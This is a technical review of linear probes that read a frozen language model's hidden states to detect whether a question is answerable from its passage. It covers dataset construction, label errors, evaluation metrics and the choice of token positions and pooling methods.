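# Probes on Frozen Language-Model Activations for Detecting Whether a Question Is Answerable from Its Context

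## The task and the parts of a probe

An answerability probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts whether a given passage contains enough information to answer a given question. The language model stays unchanged. Researchers build these probes because models often answer even when the passage lacks the information. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models in *Knowing Before Answering*, using questions with five documents each. The smaller models, and those without instruction tuning (training to follow a user's requests), tended to answer every question even when the prompt told them to refuse if the documents were insufficient. This problem matters most in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers from documents fetched by a search system, because the search sometimes fetches the wrong ones.

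The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD2.0*), a public collection of reading-comprehension questions, includes a paragraph on Norman architecture. According to the paragraph, the Norman period in England follows the Anglo-Saxon and precedes the Early Gothic, while in Sicily the Normans developed a style called Norman-Arab. The dataset lists Early Gothic as the answer to "What architecture type came after Norman in England?" and marks "What architecture type came after Early Gothic?" as having no answer. Suppose a model replies "Early Gothic" to the first question and "Norman-Arab" to the second. Both replies name an architectural style from the paragraph and sound equally confident, so a user who has not read the paragraph cannot tell which reply it supports.

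Suppose the model had replied "Decorated Gothic" to the unanswerable question. The reply would be true, since that is the next English style. But the question would still be unanswerable from the paragraph, and the model would have answered from something other than the paragraph.

### What the label covers

*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) defines the task as mapping a context and a question, $(c, q)$, to a label $y \in \{0,1\}$, where 1 means the context does not contain enough information to answer the question. The choice of which class to label 1 is arbitrary. *EQuANt (Enhanced Question Answer Network)* (Aubet, Danks and Zhu, 2019) uses 1 for questions that do have an answer, so a high score can mean opposite things in two papers.

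The answerability label belongs to the question-context pair and is fixed before any model sees the text, so it doesn't depend on whether a model answers correctly. A model that replies "Anglo-Saxon" to the answerable Norman question is wrong, but the question's label is still "answerable". *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) and *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) use much the same methods to predict such mistakes. Their correctness labels depend on what a particular model wrote, so the same item can have different labels for different models.

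Some questions have no known answer, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?" *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) introduced SelfAware, the dataset that contains this question. It includes the 1,032 of 2,858 candidate questions that three analysts independently judged unanswerable. Such questions can be distinguished from those that only lack the right context by checking whether a different passage would change the label. One more sentence about English Gothic would make the second Norman question answerable, but no passage settles whether mathematics is an invention.

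Questions with false presuppositions are harder to exclude. "When did King Harold II conquer England?" has no answer because William conquered England, not Harold. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) annotated 800 unanswerable questions in six languages. It classifies questions with false premises as invalid, and separates them from questions whose answer exists on the web but was missed by the retrieval step. SQuAD 2.0 gives the Harold question the same "unanswerable" label as the Gothic one. A probe trained on SQuAD 2.0 therefore learns from both false premises and missing information, even though the formal definition mentions only missing information.

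Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, distinguish a passage that lacks the answer from an incomplete question, such as a math problem with a missing quantity. Huq and colleagues add a third label for documents that contradict one another, since a model that picks one of two conflicting answers fails differently from a model with no evidence. All these cases call for something other than a plain answer, but a model may not represent them all in the same way.

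### Hidden states in a frozen model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Both models that Lavi and colleagues studied, for instance, split "unanswerable" so that its first token is "un". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out the arithmetic for the decoder-only transformer, the design behind most current models. Leaving out some normalisation steps, each layer adds two terms to the vector it receives:

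$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention}_t^{(\ell)} + \text{feedforward}_t^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state, the vector for token $t$ after layer $\ell$. The feedforward term depends only on that token's vector. The attention term brings in information from other tokens, and it is the only way information about the passage can reach a question token.

Attention runs in one direction. For each pair of tokens the layer computes a relevance score $r_{t,s}$, adds a mask $M_{t,s}$, and turns the result into weights:

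$$\alpha_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(r_{t,s} + M_{t,s})}{\sum_{s'} \exp(r_{t,s'} + M_{t,s'})}$$

The causal mask is 0 when token $s$ comes at or before token $t$ and minus infinity when it comes later, so later tokens get a weight of exactly zero.

When the Norman paragraph comes before the question, as it does in the prompts Lavi and colleagues use, its tokens therefore have the same hidden states for both questions. Both questions also begin with "What architecture type came after", so the hidden states of those tokens match too. The hidden states can first differ at "Norman" in one question and "Early" in the other, so anything the model computes about answerability must appear there or later. The hidden state of the last prompt token, which the model processes just before it starts its reply, can draw on the whole passage and question.

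In a frozen model, the weights stay fixed while the researcher trains the probe. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the models in Lavi and colleagues' experiments, has about eight billion weights, 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. A prompt of 300 tokens produces 9,600 hidden states, one per token at each layer. A linear probe on one hidden state has 4,096 weights plus an offset, and training changes only those. Attaching the probe does not change the model's replies.

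### Five steps from examples to a decision

Probe studies differ in many details, but the procedure has a common skeleton.

1. Collect context–question pairs with labels, usually in equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable. The sets can be small: Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, trained each probe on 800 examples, and Lavi and colleagues used 1,200.
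2. Run the model over each prompt and store the hidden states. Kamiński and colleagues do this in a single forward pass per example, with no reply generated, and save every layer.
3. Choose one vector per example by fixing a layer and a token position. Kamiński and colleagues, like Huq and colleagues, take the last prompt token and compare layers. Slobodkin and colleagues took the final layer at the first token of the reply.
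4. Fit a classifier to those vectors. The usual choice is logistic regression, which learns a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ and outputs $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
5. Set a threshold on held-out examples, and flag a question as unanswerable when its score passes it.

Step 4 has a simpler variant. Lavi and colleagues average the hidden states of the unanswerable examples, average those of the answerable ones, and subtract:

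$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{unanswerable}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{answerable})$$

The result is a direction, a fixed vector in the space of hidden states. The score is the dot product of a new hidden state with this direction, scaled to length one. This score has no natural range, so the threshold in step 5 has to be set from data, whereas logistic regression has a default threshold of 0.5. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) builds its reader from the same difference of means.

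A trained probe takes little compute to run. The model has to process the prompt anyway before it can reply, and the probe adds one dot product.

### Precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

Take ten questions, five of each kind, and a probe whose higher scores mean "more likely unanswerable". Say the unanswerable questions score 0.95, 0.88, 0.81, 0.62 and 0.30, and the answerable ones 0.70, 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.08. A threshold of 0.5 gives this confusion table:

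| | Flagged as unanswerable | Passed as answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable (5) | 4 | 1 |
| Answerable (5) | 2 | 3 |

Precision for the unanswerable class is the share of flags that are right, 4 of 6, or 0.67. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the probe catches, 4 of 5, or 0.80. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 0.73$$

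In the same table, the answerable class has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.67. The macro-averaged F1, which is the unweighted mean of the two classes' F1 scores, is 0.70.

All of these values change with the threshold. Raising it to 0.75 leaves only three questions flagged, all correctly, so precision for the unanswerable class rises to 1.00, recall falls to 0.60 and F1 becomes 0.75. AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random unanswerable question scores higher than a random answerable one. Here the unanswerable question scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5. The name refers to the area under a curve that plots, for every possible threshold, the share of unanswerable questions correctly flagged against the share of answerable ones wrongly flagged.

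The F1 score for a single class depends on how common that class is. A classifier that labels every question unanswerable has perfect recall for that class, and on a balanced test set its F1 is 0.67. Slobodkin and colleagues report F1 for the unanswerable class on test sets with different class balances. Their Natural Questions set has 7,719 unanswerable questions and 3,489 answerable ones, so this classifier would score 0.82. Their MuSiQue set has 1,316 unanswerable and 1,950 answerable, so it would score 0.57. An F1 of 0.80 would therefore be slightly below this baseline on Natural Questions but well above it on MuSiQue.

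Researchers also compute precision, recall and F1 from a model's own replies. In this method, called direct generation, the model writes a reply and researchers record whether it answered or abstained. Slobodkin and colleagues matched replies against a list of phrases such as "I don't know" and "N/A", while Lavi and colleagues had another language model classify them. Neither method measures whether an attempted answer is correct. A model that never abstains has a recall of zero on unanswerable questions, and so an F1 of zero. Direct generation usually has no AUROC to compare with the probe's, because a reply alone doesn't provide a score for ranking questions.

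### From trained answerability heads to probes

Detecting unanswerable questions began as something engineers trained into the reading-comprehension model itself. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, introduced SQuAD 2.0 and tested three systems that learned a no-answer probability along with the answer. Each system abstained when that probability passed a threshold, which the researchers tuned separately for each one. The best reached 66.3 on the dataset's own F1, against 89.5 for people and 48.9 for abstaining every time. (That F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer and gives full marks for abstaining on an unanswerable question, so it is not comparable with the classification F1 of probe studies.)

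Aubet and colleagues describe two variations. Levy and colleagues (2017) had a reading model abstain when its confidence in its best answer fell below a cut-off, and Liu and colleagues (2018) added a module that judged answerability and trained it jointly with the rest of the model. Two other systems, Read+Verify and U-Net, used a separate verifier to check a proposed answer.

Aubet and colleagues themselves started from QANet, a small reader that always returns an answer. Before changing its design they noticed something that anticipates the later probing work. QANet, which they had trained only on answerable questions, gave lower probabilities on average to every candidate answer when the question was unanswerable. They then attached an answerability module and trained the network on a combined loss:

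$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\mathcal{L}_0^{(i)} + \delta^{(i)}\left(\mathcal{L}_1^{(i)} + \mathcal{L}_2^{(i)}\right)\right]$$

$\mathcal{L}_0$ penalises a wrong answerability judgement, $\mathcal{L}_1$ a wrong start position for the answer, and $\mathcal{L}_2$ a wrong end position. The factor $\delta$ is 1 for answerable questions and 0 otherwise, so an unanswerable question trains only the answerability judgement. Two of the three designs returned the same probability for every question, roughly the share of answerable questions in the training data. The third judged answerability correctly 70.3% of the time, on a test set where calling every question answerable would be correct about 50% of the time.

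Joint training of this kind can produce a working detector, but it cannot show what the reader encoded beforehand, because the training itself puts the signal there. Slobodkin and colleagues instead kept their models frozen and fitted logistic regression to the hidden states. They wanted to know whether a model that wrongly answers an unanswerable question still represents internally that the question is unanswerable. Their models were instruction-tuned, had 11 to 30 billion parameters, and replied in free text. They fitted the classifiers once with a plain prompt and once with an abstain prompt, which tells the model it may reply that the question is unanswerable. Under the plain prompt, the classifiers detected unanswerable questions far better than the models' own replies did. As a control, they fitted the same kind of classifier to the initial embeddings, the vectors before attention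 has mixed in anything from the passage, and it scored much lower.

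## How answerable and unanswerable examples are made

A probe learns whatever separates its two training classes, and answerability is rarely the only difference between them. If the unanswerable questions contain more negations or come with off-topic passages, a probe can score well without detecting whether the passage supports an answer. These shortcuts depend on how the unanswerable examples were made. Some datasets pair an existing passage with a new question, while others keep the question and change the passage.

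### Changing the question

SQuAD 2.0 combines the answerable questions from an earlier version of the dataset with 53,775 unanswerable ones about the same paragraphs. Rajpurkar and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write the unanswerable questions. Each worker saw a whole article and wrote up to five questions per paragraph that could not be answered from that paragraph alone. Each question had to refer to something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whales and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The worker asked for the name of the treaty, and the Act is the plausible wrong answer.

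The plausible answer prevents a system from spotting unanswerable questions just by checking whether the paragraph contains anything of the right type. When people or reading systems wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the worker's plausible one. Automatic methods produced much easier examples. On the dataset's own F1 measure, the best system scored 67.6 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 83.0 when the unanswerable examples paired a question with another paragraph from the same article, and 89.6 when a program had swapped names, numbers or antonyms in the question.

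Both classes share paragraphs, so the paragraph alone reveals little about whether a question is answerable, although it reveals something in the training set, where 157 of the 442 articles have no unanswerable questions. The wording of the question is a bigger risk, because the two classes come from different writing tasks. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 unanswerable questions and found that 9 involved a negation, 20 an antonym, and 21 a swapped name, number or date. One question asks which pharmacy functions "have never been outsourced", where the paragraph describes some that have. A probe could learn to associate the word "never" with unanswerable questions. For another 24 questions, the paragraph did not imply any answer, which is closest to the case where a search system fetches the wrong document.

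### Changing the passage

Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia article. Where annotators found an answer, they marked a "long answer", usually a paragraph, and often a short answer inside it. Slobodkin and colleagues built answerable examples from queries that had both, with the long answer as the passage. For an unanswerable example they chose another paragraph from the same article:

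$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \,\neq\, p_{\text{long}}} \frac{e(q)\cdot e(p)}{\lVert e(q)\rVert\,\lVert e(p)\rVert}$$

Here $e$ is Sentence-BERT, a model that maps texts with similar meanings to similar vectors, and the fraction is the cosine similarity between the query $q$ and a paragraph $p$. The result is the paragraph, excluding the long answer, that is closest in meaning to the query. This keeps the passage on topic, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting a change of subject.

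The rule does not check that the chosen paragraph lacks the answer. Articles repeat information, and picking the most similar paragraph makes it more likely that the answer appears there too. Lavi and colleagues give an example in which the query is where in the body the ileum is. The label is "unanswerable" even though the paragraph describes the ileum as the last part of the small intestine.

The queries also differ between the classes. The test set has 4,230 more unanswerable examples than answerable ones, so at least that many unanswerable queries have no answerable counterpart. Some may be recognisable from their form. According to *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, annotators of Natural Questions marked 14% of its questions as bad. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) examined 100 of the dataset's unanswerable queries and found that 20, such as "all I want for christmas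 is you mariah carey tour", were not questions. If such queries fall mainly in the unanswerable class, a probe can learn to detect search phrases.

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) uses the same questions in both classes. It chains single-step questions into longer ones. For example, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" combines "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba). It excludes pairs of steps if a trained reading model could answer the first without any passage, or the second with the first step's answer masked out. To make a question unanswerable, it picks one step at random and rebuilds the 20-paragraph context so that the answer to that step appears nowhere in it. The filler paragraphs come from a pool of paragraphs that answer other questions, so their style should not reveal them.

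Slobodkin and colleagues used a shorter version that contains only the supporting paragraphs. In the unanswerable examples, they replaced the paragraph supporting a step with the most similar paragraph that did not support it. Kamiński and colleagues turned this into strict minimal pairs, in which every question appears in both classes. Their replacement is the most similar paragraph that contains none of the steps' answers.

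In the minimal-pair form, the question alone cannot reveal the label, and a classifier that sees only word counts does no better than chance. A probe has to use the relation between the question and the paragraphs, or between the paragraphs themselves. In the answerable version of the Namibia question, both paragraphs mention Sam Nujoma. If the replacement paragraph doesn't, a probe could still take a shortcut by detecting that the two paragraphs are no longer connected, without identifying which fact is missing.

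The yes/no dataset BoolQ_3L has a similar problem. Its unanswerable examples combine questions and passages from similar items. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* that this captures only one type of unanswerability. A probe trained on BoolQ_3L may learn to detect mismatched pairs, which would be little help with SQuAD 2.0, where unanswerable questions were written about the paragraphs they are paired with.

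### Keeping the model's memory out

SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue all draw on Wikipedia, which is standard training material for language models. A model may therefore be able to answer who succeeded Nujoma even when the paragraph is missing. The question is still unanswerable from its context, but the hidden state may resemble that of a question the model can answer. In a minimal pair, what the model memorized in training is the same for both versions, so it can make the classes harder to tell apart but cannot create a difference between them. In Natural Questions, the classes contain different queries, so one class could happen to cover better-known facts, and a probe might then detect the model's familiarity with those facts instead of answerability.

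Heindrich and colleagues built a dataset that labels questions by whether the person they ask about is familiar. A short article mentions a person, and the question asks for the person's age, which the article never gives. The question is labeled answerable for the actor Gerard Butler and unanswerable for "Tania Scott". Both would be unanswerable if the labels depended on whether the context contains the answer.

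Models can answer many benchmark questions from memory. In *RepLiQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) gave several models questions from the TriviaQA dataset with and without the accompanying documents. Removing the documents did not significantly lower the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the replies. To rule out answers from memory, they built RepLiQA from 17,954 documents of about 1,000 words each. Paid writers invented the people, places and events in these documents, so no model could have read about them beforehand.

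Unusually, RepLiQA's question writers saw only an automatic summary of each document and wrote five questions from it. Other annotators then read the full document and answered the questions they could, tagging the rest, about 21%, as unanswerable. The writers did not know which questions would be unanswerable, so they had no reason to word them differently. The wording may still differ, for example if vaguer questions are more often unanswerable. The contractor did not save the summaries, so researchers cannot check how the questions relate to them.

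The protection against memory also lasts only until models train on the documents. Monteiro and colleagues released the documents in five batches between June 2024 and June 2025. They tested Llama 3 8B before the first release, so it cannot have trained on them, but a model trained since then may have.

### Three versions of each question

Huq and colleagues combined invented facts with matched versions of each question. They built the benchmark, which has one version of each question for each of their three labels, as follows:

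1. They sampled 797 questions, with answers and supporting documents, from each of TriviaQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA (a dataset of multi-step questions). This gave 2,391 base questions.
2. They used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to replace the named entities in the documents with counterfactual ones. Each entity got the same replacement wherever it appeared, and no two entities shared a replacement.
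3. For each question they retrieved other documents from the dataset with BM25, a standard search method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query.
4. They assembled three sets of five documents for each question, giving 7,173 items.
5. They divided the questions into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, with the aim of keeping all versions of a question in the same part.

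| Label | Documents with an answer | Other retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | The supporting document | 4 |
| Insufficient | None | 5 |
| Conflicting | The supporting document and a copy with a different answer | 3 |

Suppose the substitution replaces Pohamba with an invented politician called Ekandjo. The sufficient version contains one document that names Ekandjo as Nujoma's successor. The conflicting version adds a copy of that document that names someone else, and the insufficient version contains neither document. The researchers used Gemini to check that the answer did not appear in any of the other retrieved documents, and one of them checked a tenth of the items by hand and found no errors.

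Each question appears once under every label, so a probe cannot predict the label from the question alone, but it could still rely on superficial differences between the documents. The sufficient version contains a document about the question's subject, while the insufficient version contains only documents from other questions. A probe that separated the two by topical relevance would fail on a SQuAD 2.0 paragraph that is on topic but lacks the answer. The conflicting version contains two nearly identical documents, so a probe could detect the duplication and ignore the contradiction. Adding items with two nearly identical documents that agree would test for this.

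Huq and colleagues tested whether their probes relied on surface wording. They translated the documents of 60 items into another language and back, which changes the phrasing but keeps the meaning. Accuracy was 0.83 and 0.80 for two models, compared with 0.89 and 0.88 on the original test set. The probes don't depend much on exact wording, though 60 items is a small sample. Back-translation leaves relevance and duplication in place, so it doesn't test whether the probes use those as shortcuts.

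The same question and supporting document could appear in both the training and test sets. If all three versions of each question had stayed together, the number of test items would be a multiple of three. Huq and colleagues report 1,435, so at least one question in the test set must be missing a version. A split by item would give this number, which is 20% of 7,173 rounded up, and could put versions of the same question in both sets.

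Huq and colleagues also ran the models without documents to check that they could not answer from memory. Accuracy on the three labels ranged from 0.24 to 0.36 across the 16 models, close to the 0.33 expected from guessing, and Huq and colleagues concluded that the substitution had worked. But this is weak evidence, because the three versions of a question become the same prompt without documents, and any one reply is correct for one version and wrong for the other two. Accuracy would be about one third even if the model remembered every answer. A better test is how often the reply matches the substituted answer, which should be close to zero. Huq and colleagues mention this measure but report scores for the labels instead.

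The substitution itself is a stronger safeguard, since a model that learned "Pohamba" in training will not produce "Ekandjo" from memory. But it may also introduce a cue, because the document with the answer now contradicts what the model learned, and a probe could detect that contradiction.

### Wrong labels

Lavi and colleagues examined 100 items that their direction-based method had misclassified, 50 from SQuAD 2.0 and 50 from Natural Questions, with equal numbers of each class. They sorted the errors by cause:

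| Cause | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method failed on a sound example | 34 | 19 | 53 |
| The label was wrong | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| The answer was in the passage but not clearly tied to the question | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Faulty grammar made the question unclear | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| The passage made sense only with its title | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Only 53% of the apparent errors were clear failures of the method, and another 26% were wrong labels. Most of the wrong labels came from Natural Questions, where 11 of the 25 misclassified "unanswerable" items were mislabelled, which is consistent with how Slobodkin and colleagues chose the paragraphs. Other cases depend on judgement. For example, one SQuAD 2.0 question asks for a "MAC agent" when the passage mentions an "MCA agent", and a reader could treat that as a typing error or as a question with no answer.

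Wrong labels limit the accuracy that anyone can measure. If a detector is right about a fraction $a$ of the items, and a fraction $e$ of the labels are wrong independently of the detector's mistakes, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector would score 95%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 86%. But real label errors often follow a pattern. A probe trained on examples with the same pattern may learn to reproduce the errors, and could then score above 95%.

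The 26% overstates the share of wrong labels in the datasets, because Lavi and colleagues looked only at misclassified items, where wrong labels are concentrated. Suppose the detector that is right 90% of the time is tested on 1,000 items, 50 of which have wrong labels. It makes 95 real mistakes on the 950 correctly labelled items. It also gets 45 of the other 50 right, but these count as errors because the labels are wrong. So 45 of its 140 apparent errors, or 32%, come from wrong labels, although only 5% of all the labels are wrong. With a perfect detector, all the apparent errors would come from wrong labels.

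Estimating how often labels are wrong overall requires a random sample. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that 7 of 100 randomly chosen questions labeled unanswerable in SQuAD 2.0 were answerable. For MuSiQue, a member of Trivedi's team judged 50 random items and agreed with the label on 45. With only 50 items, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%.

Some questions labeled answerable are mislabeled too. In *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021), annotators reviewed yes/no questions that already had an answer in the original datasets. They marked 9% of those from TyDi QA and 13% of those from BoolQ-X as unanswerable. One of these questions was whether US Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, but the passage did not mention Australia.

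### Class balance and real questions

Half of the 4,000 examples that Lavi and colleagues took from each dataset are unanswerable, as are half of the 600 that Kamiński and colleagues used from each of SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. In the benchmark of Huq and colleagues, two thirds of the items lack a single supported answer. The share is lower when people write questions without seeing the document. RepLiQA has 21% unanswerable questions, and Rajpurkar and colleagues report 9.5% for NewsQA, whose question writers also worked from summaries. In a deployed system, the share depends on the users and the quality of the search. If unanswerable questions are rarer there than in the test set, a larger share of the probe's flags will be false alarms.

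The questions may differ as well as the proportions. For *Question Answering for Privacy Policies*, legal experts reviewed 573 questions that a company's privacy policy did not answer. Of the relevant, clearly phrased ones, 95.7% asked about something a reader could reasonably expect a privacy policy to cover. SQuAD 2.0's crowdworkers, by contrast, could see the paragraph and based their questions on what it contained. RepLiQA's questions are more like the privacy questions because their writers had not read the documents.

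## Which token or pooled vector to read

A probe usually reads one vector per example, even though each layer produces a hidden state for every token. Most answerability studies use the hidden state at the end of the prompt, although they describe that position in different ways. The main alternative is pooling, which combines the hidden states of several tokens into one vector.

### The last prompt token and the first reply token

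Heindrich and colleagues, Huq and colleagues, and Kamiński and colleagues all read the activation at the last prompt token. Huq and colleagues chose it because earlier research suggested it carries information about the whole input. Kamiński and colleagues also saved an average of the activations over tokens but used the last token throughout, so their results don't show which works better.

Slobodkin and colleagues describe their vector as the hidden state of the first generated token, which could mean either of two vectors. Suppose the prompt has $n$ tokens and the model replies "Early Gothic". The model computes the probabilities for the first reply token from the hidden state at the last prompt token:

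$$p(\text{first reply token}) = \text{softmax}\left(W\,N(h_n^{(L)})\right)$$

Here $L$ is the last layer, $N$ is a normalisation step, and $W$ is a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The model then adds "Early" to the text and computes a new hidden state, $h_{n+1}$, from which it predicts "Gothic". So "the state of the first generated token" can mean $h_n$, which predicts "Early", or $h_{n+1}$, which the model computes after choosing "Early". *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by defining its vector as the one at the final prompt position, just before the first answer token.

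The difference matters because $h_{n+1}$ requires the model to generate a token and starts from that token's embedding. If the model has just written "un" to begin "unanswerable", a probe on $h_{n+1}$ could succeed by recognising that token, which is already visible in the reply. Slobodkin and colleagues probably used the state that predicts the first token, since they say their representations come after the model encodes the question and before it decodes the answer. If so, they read the last prompt token, at least for OPT-IML, their one decoder-only model.

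Their other two models, Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2, are encoder-decoders, in which an encoder processes the prompt and a separate decoder generates the reply. The decoder begins with a start token that is the same for every prompt, and it attends to the encoder's hidden states. It predicts the first reply token from the hidden state at the start token, so that state plays the role of $h_n$ even though the start token is not part of the prompt.

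### Why the order of passage and question matters

When the passage comes before the question in a decoder-only model, the causal mask prevents passage tokens from attending to the question. A token in the Norman paragraph can represent the fact that Early Gothic followed Norman architecture, but not whether that fact answers the question. Only tokens from the end of the question onwards can attend to both texts in full.

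The last prompt token can attend to the whole prompt, but this doesn't guarantee that its hidden state contains the relevant information. However, the model predicts its first reply token from that state, so training favors collecting whatever helps with the prediction there. Information about whether the passage contains an answer will often help, especially if the model may abstain.

If the question comes first, the passage's tokens can attend to it, so the hidden state at "Gothic" could encode that this word answers the question. The question's tokens cannot attend to the passage. In a minimal pair where only the passage differs, they would therefore have identical hidden states, and a probe on any of them would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The last prompt token can still attend to both texts.

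Heindrich and colleagues, Lavi and colleagues and *You Only Pass Once* all put the passage before the question. Under a causal mask, activations at the passage tokens then can't depend on the question, so a probe that reads only those tokens could at best learn which passages tend to come with unanswerable questions. The encoders in Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2 have no causal mask, so their passage activations can depend on the question whichever comes first.

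### Tokens from the chat template

Chat models receive the user's text inside a template. The Llama 3 template adds an end-of-turn marker after the user's text, then a short header that introduces the assistant's reply. These tokens come after the passage and question, so the activations at any of them could hold a summary of both.

Template tokens are also the same in every prompt. If a prompt ends with the question, the last token may be a question mark in one example and a word in another, and the hidden state partly reflects that difference. A probe could use this as a shortcut if one class contains more search phrases without question marks. At a template token, the starting embedding is always the same, so any difference between two hidden states must come from earlier text. A probe can still pick up differences in wording through attention, but not from the token it reads.

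Lavi and colleagues searched over the template positions. For every layer and position, they computed a direction from the difference of means, added it to the hidden states of validation examples, and measured how much more likely the model became to start its reply with "un". They kept the direction with the largest effect. It came from the last position for seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, and from the fourth position from the end for Gemma 3 on MuSiQue.

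This search measures the effect on the reply, so it doesn't show that the last position is best for detection. A vector added at the last position directly changes the hidden state that predicts the first reply token, while one added earlier can affect that prediction only through attention in later layers. The last position therefore has an advantage in this search even if an earlier one separates the classes equally well.

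To test whether a second position adds information, the researchers also summed the scores of the two best directions from different layers and positions. The average F1 rose from 72.6 to 73.3 with the original thresholds, and from 82.3 to 82.5 with a threshold set separately for each dataset. The gains are small, so the positions probably carry much the same information about answerability.

### Mean, maximum and learned weights

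Mean pooling averages the hidden states of a set of tokens. Some researchers instead score each token and average the scores, as in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). For a linear score the order makes no difference:

$$w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t\right) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} w \cdot h_t$$

Averaging over a whole prompt dilutes the answerability signal when the passage comes first. If two 300-token prompts share a passage and differ only in their last 15 tokens, their first 285 hidden states are identical, so the difference between the two averages is only one twentieth of the average difference over those last 15 positions. A probe can compensate with larger weights, but these also amplify variation between passages, which has nothing to do with the question.

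Averaging also makes it easier for a probe to use some shortcuts. In MuSiQue's minimal pairs, activations at the later passage tokens may reflect the broken link between two paragraphs regardless of the question, and a mean over the prompt would include them.

Max pooling keeps the largest value across tokens, but papers differ in which values they compare. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) takes the maximum of each coordinate, so the resulting vector can combine values from several tokens' hidden states. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) scores every token along one direction and keeps the highest score. Both versions suit signals that only a few tokens carry, but one unusual token can determine the result.

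Attention pooling learns how much weight each token should get. In *ReLope* (2026), a probe for models that take both images and text, the researchers train one query vector $q$ that scores every token's hidden state. In a common form of this method, a softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$a_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_t)}{\sum_{s} \exp(q \cdot h_s)}, \qquad h_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_t a_t h_t$$

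If the query $q$ is zero, every token gets the same weight and the result is the mean. The *ReLope* probe starts with $q$ near zero and moves it away during training. The language model stays frozen because $q$ belongs to the probe, not to the model's own attention. The query adds only one parameter per hidden-state dimension, or 4,096 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Attention pooling requires more storage than reading only the last token, because training uses every token's hidden state. With 1,200 training examples and two bytes per number, the last-token states from one layer of that model take up about 10 MB, while the states for all tokens in 300-token prompts take up about 3 GB. Mean pooling avoids this extra storage because the researcher can average the states during the forward pass and save only the result.

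### Head-to-head comparisons

Few studies directly compare these choices for answerability. Slobodkin and colleagues report that averaging over all the generated tokens did worse on their development set, but they give no figures. Their result covers only generated tokens, so it doesn't show how an average over the prompt would perform.

Tests on other tasks favour different methods. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling methods on 17 properties of text, such as academic tone and hedging, using three models. The best method, a form of pooling over windows of tokens, had an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. The gap was larger on properties of intermediate difficulty, at 0.042 to 0.113. Results for the last token also varied more between models, by 0.026 compared with 0.008 for the best method. Agarwal chose each model's layer by how well mean pooling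 worked there, which may have put the last token at a disadvantage, although the rankings were similar at the other layers tested.

This advantage for pooling may not apply to answerability. Most passages in *PoolBench* are excerpts of 300 to 500 tokens with no question after them. Tone is spread across the excerpt, and nothing prompts the model to summarise it at the last token. In an answerability prompt, by contrast, the last token follows a question that the model is about to answer.

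In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, max pooling had a lower AUROC than the last token in every comparison. But the researchers estimated the directions at the last token and applied them to all the others, whose hidden states have different averages and spreads. As they point out, the result shows that a last-token direction doesn't transfer to other positions. It doesn't show how well a direction estimated from all the tokens would do.

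*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* compares pooling methods for detecting environmental, social and governance content in text. The last token worked best for environmental content, and max pooling worked best for social and governance content. The researchers suggest that the environmental task was easy enough for the last token to summarize what was needed, while the harder tasks depended on a few strong signals at other tokens.

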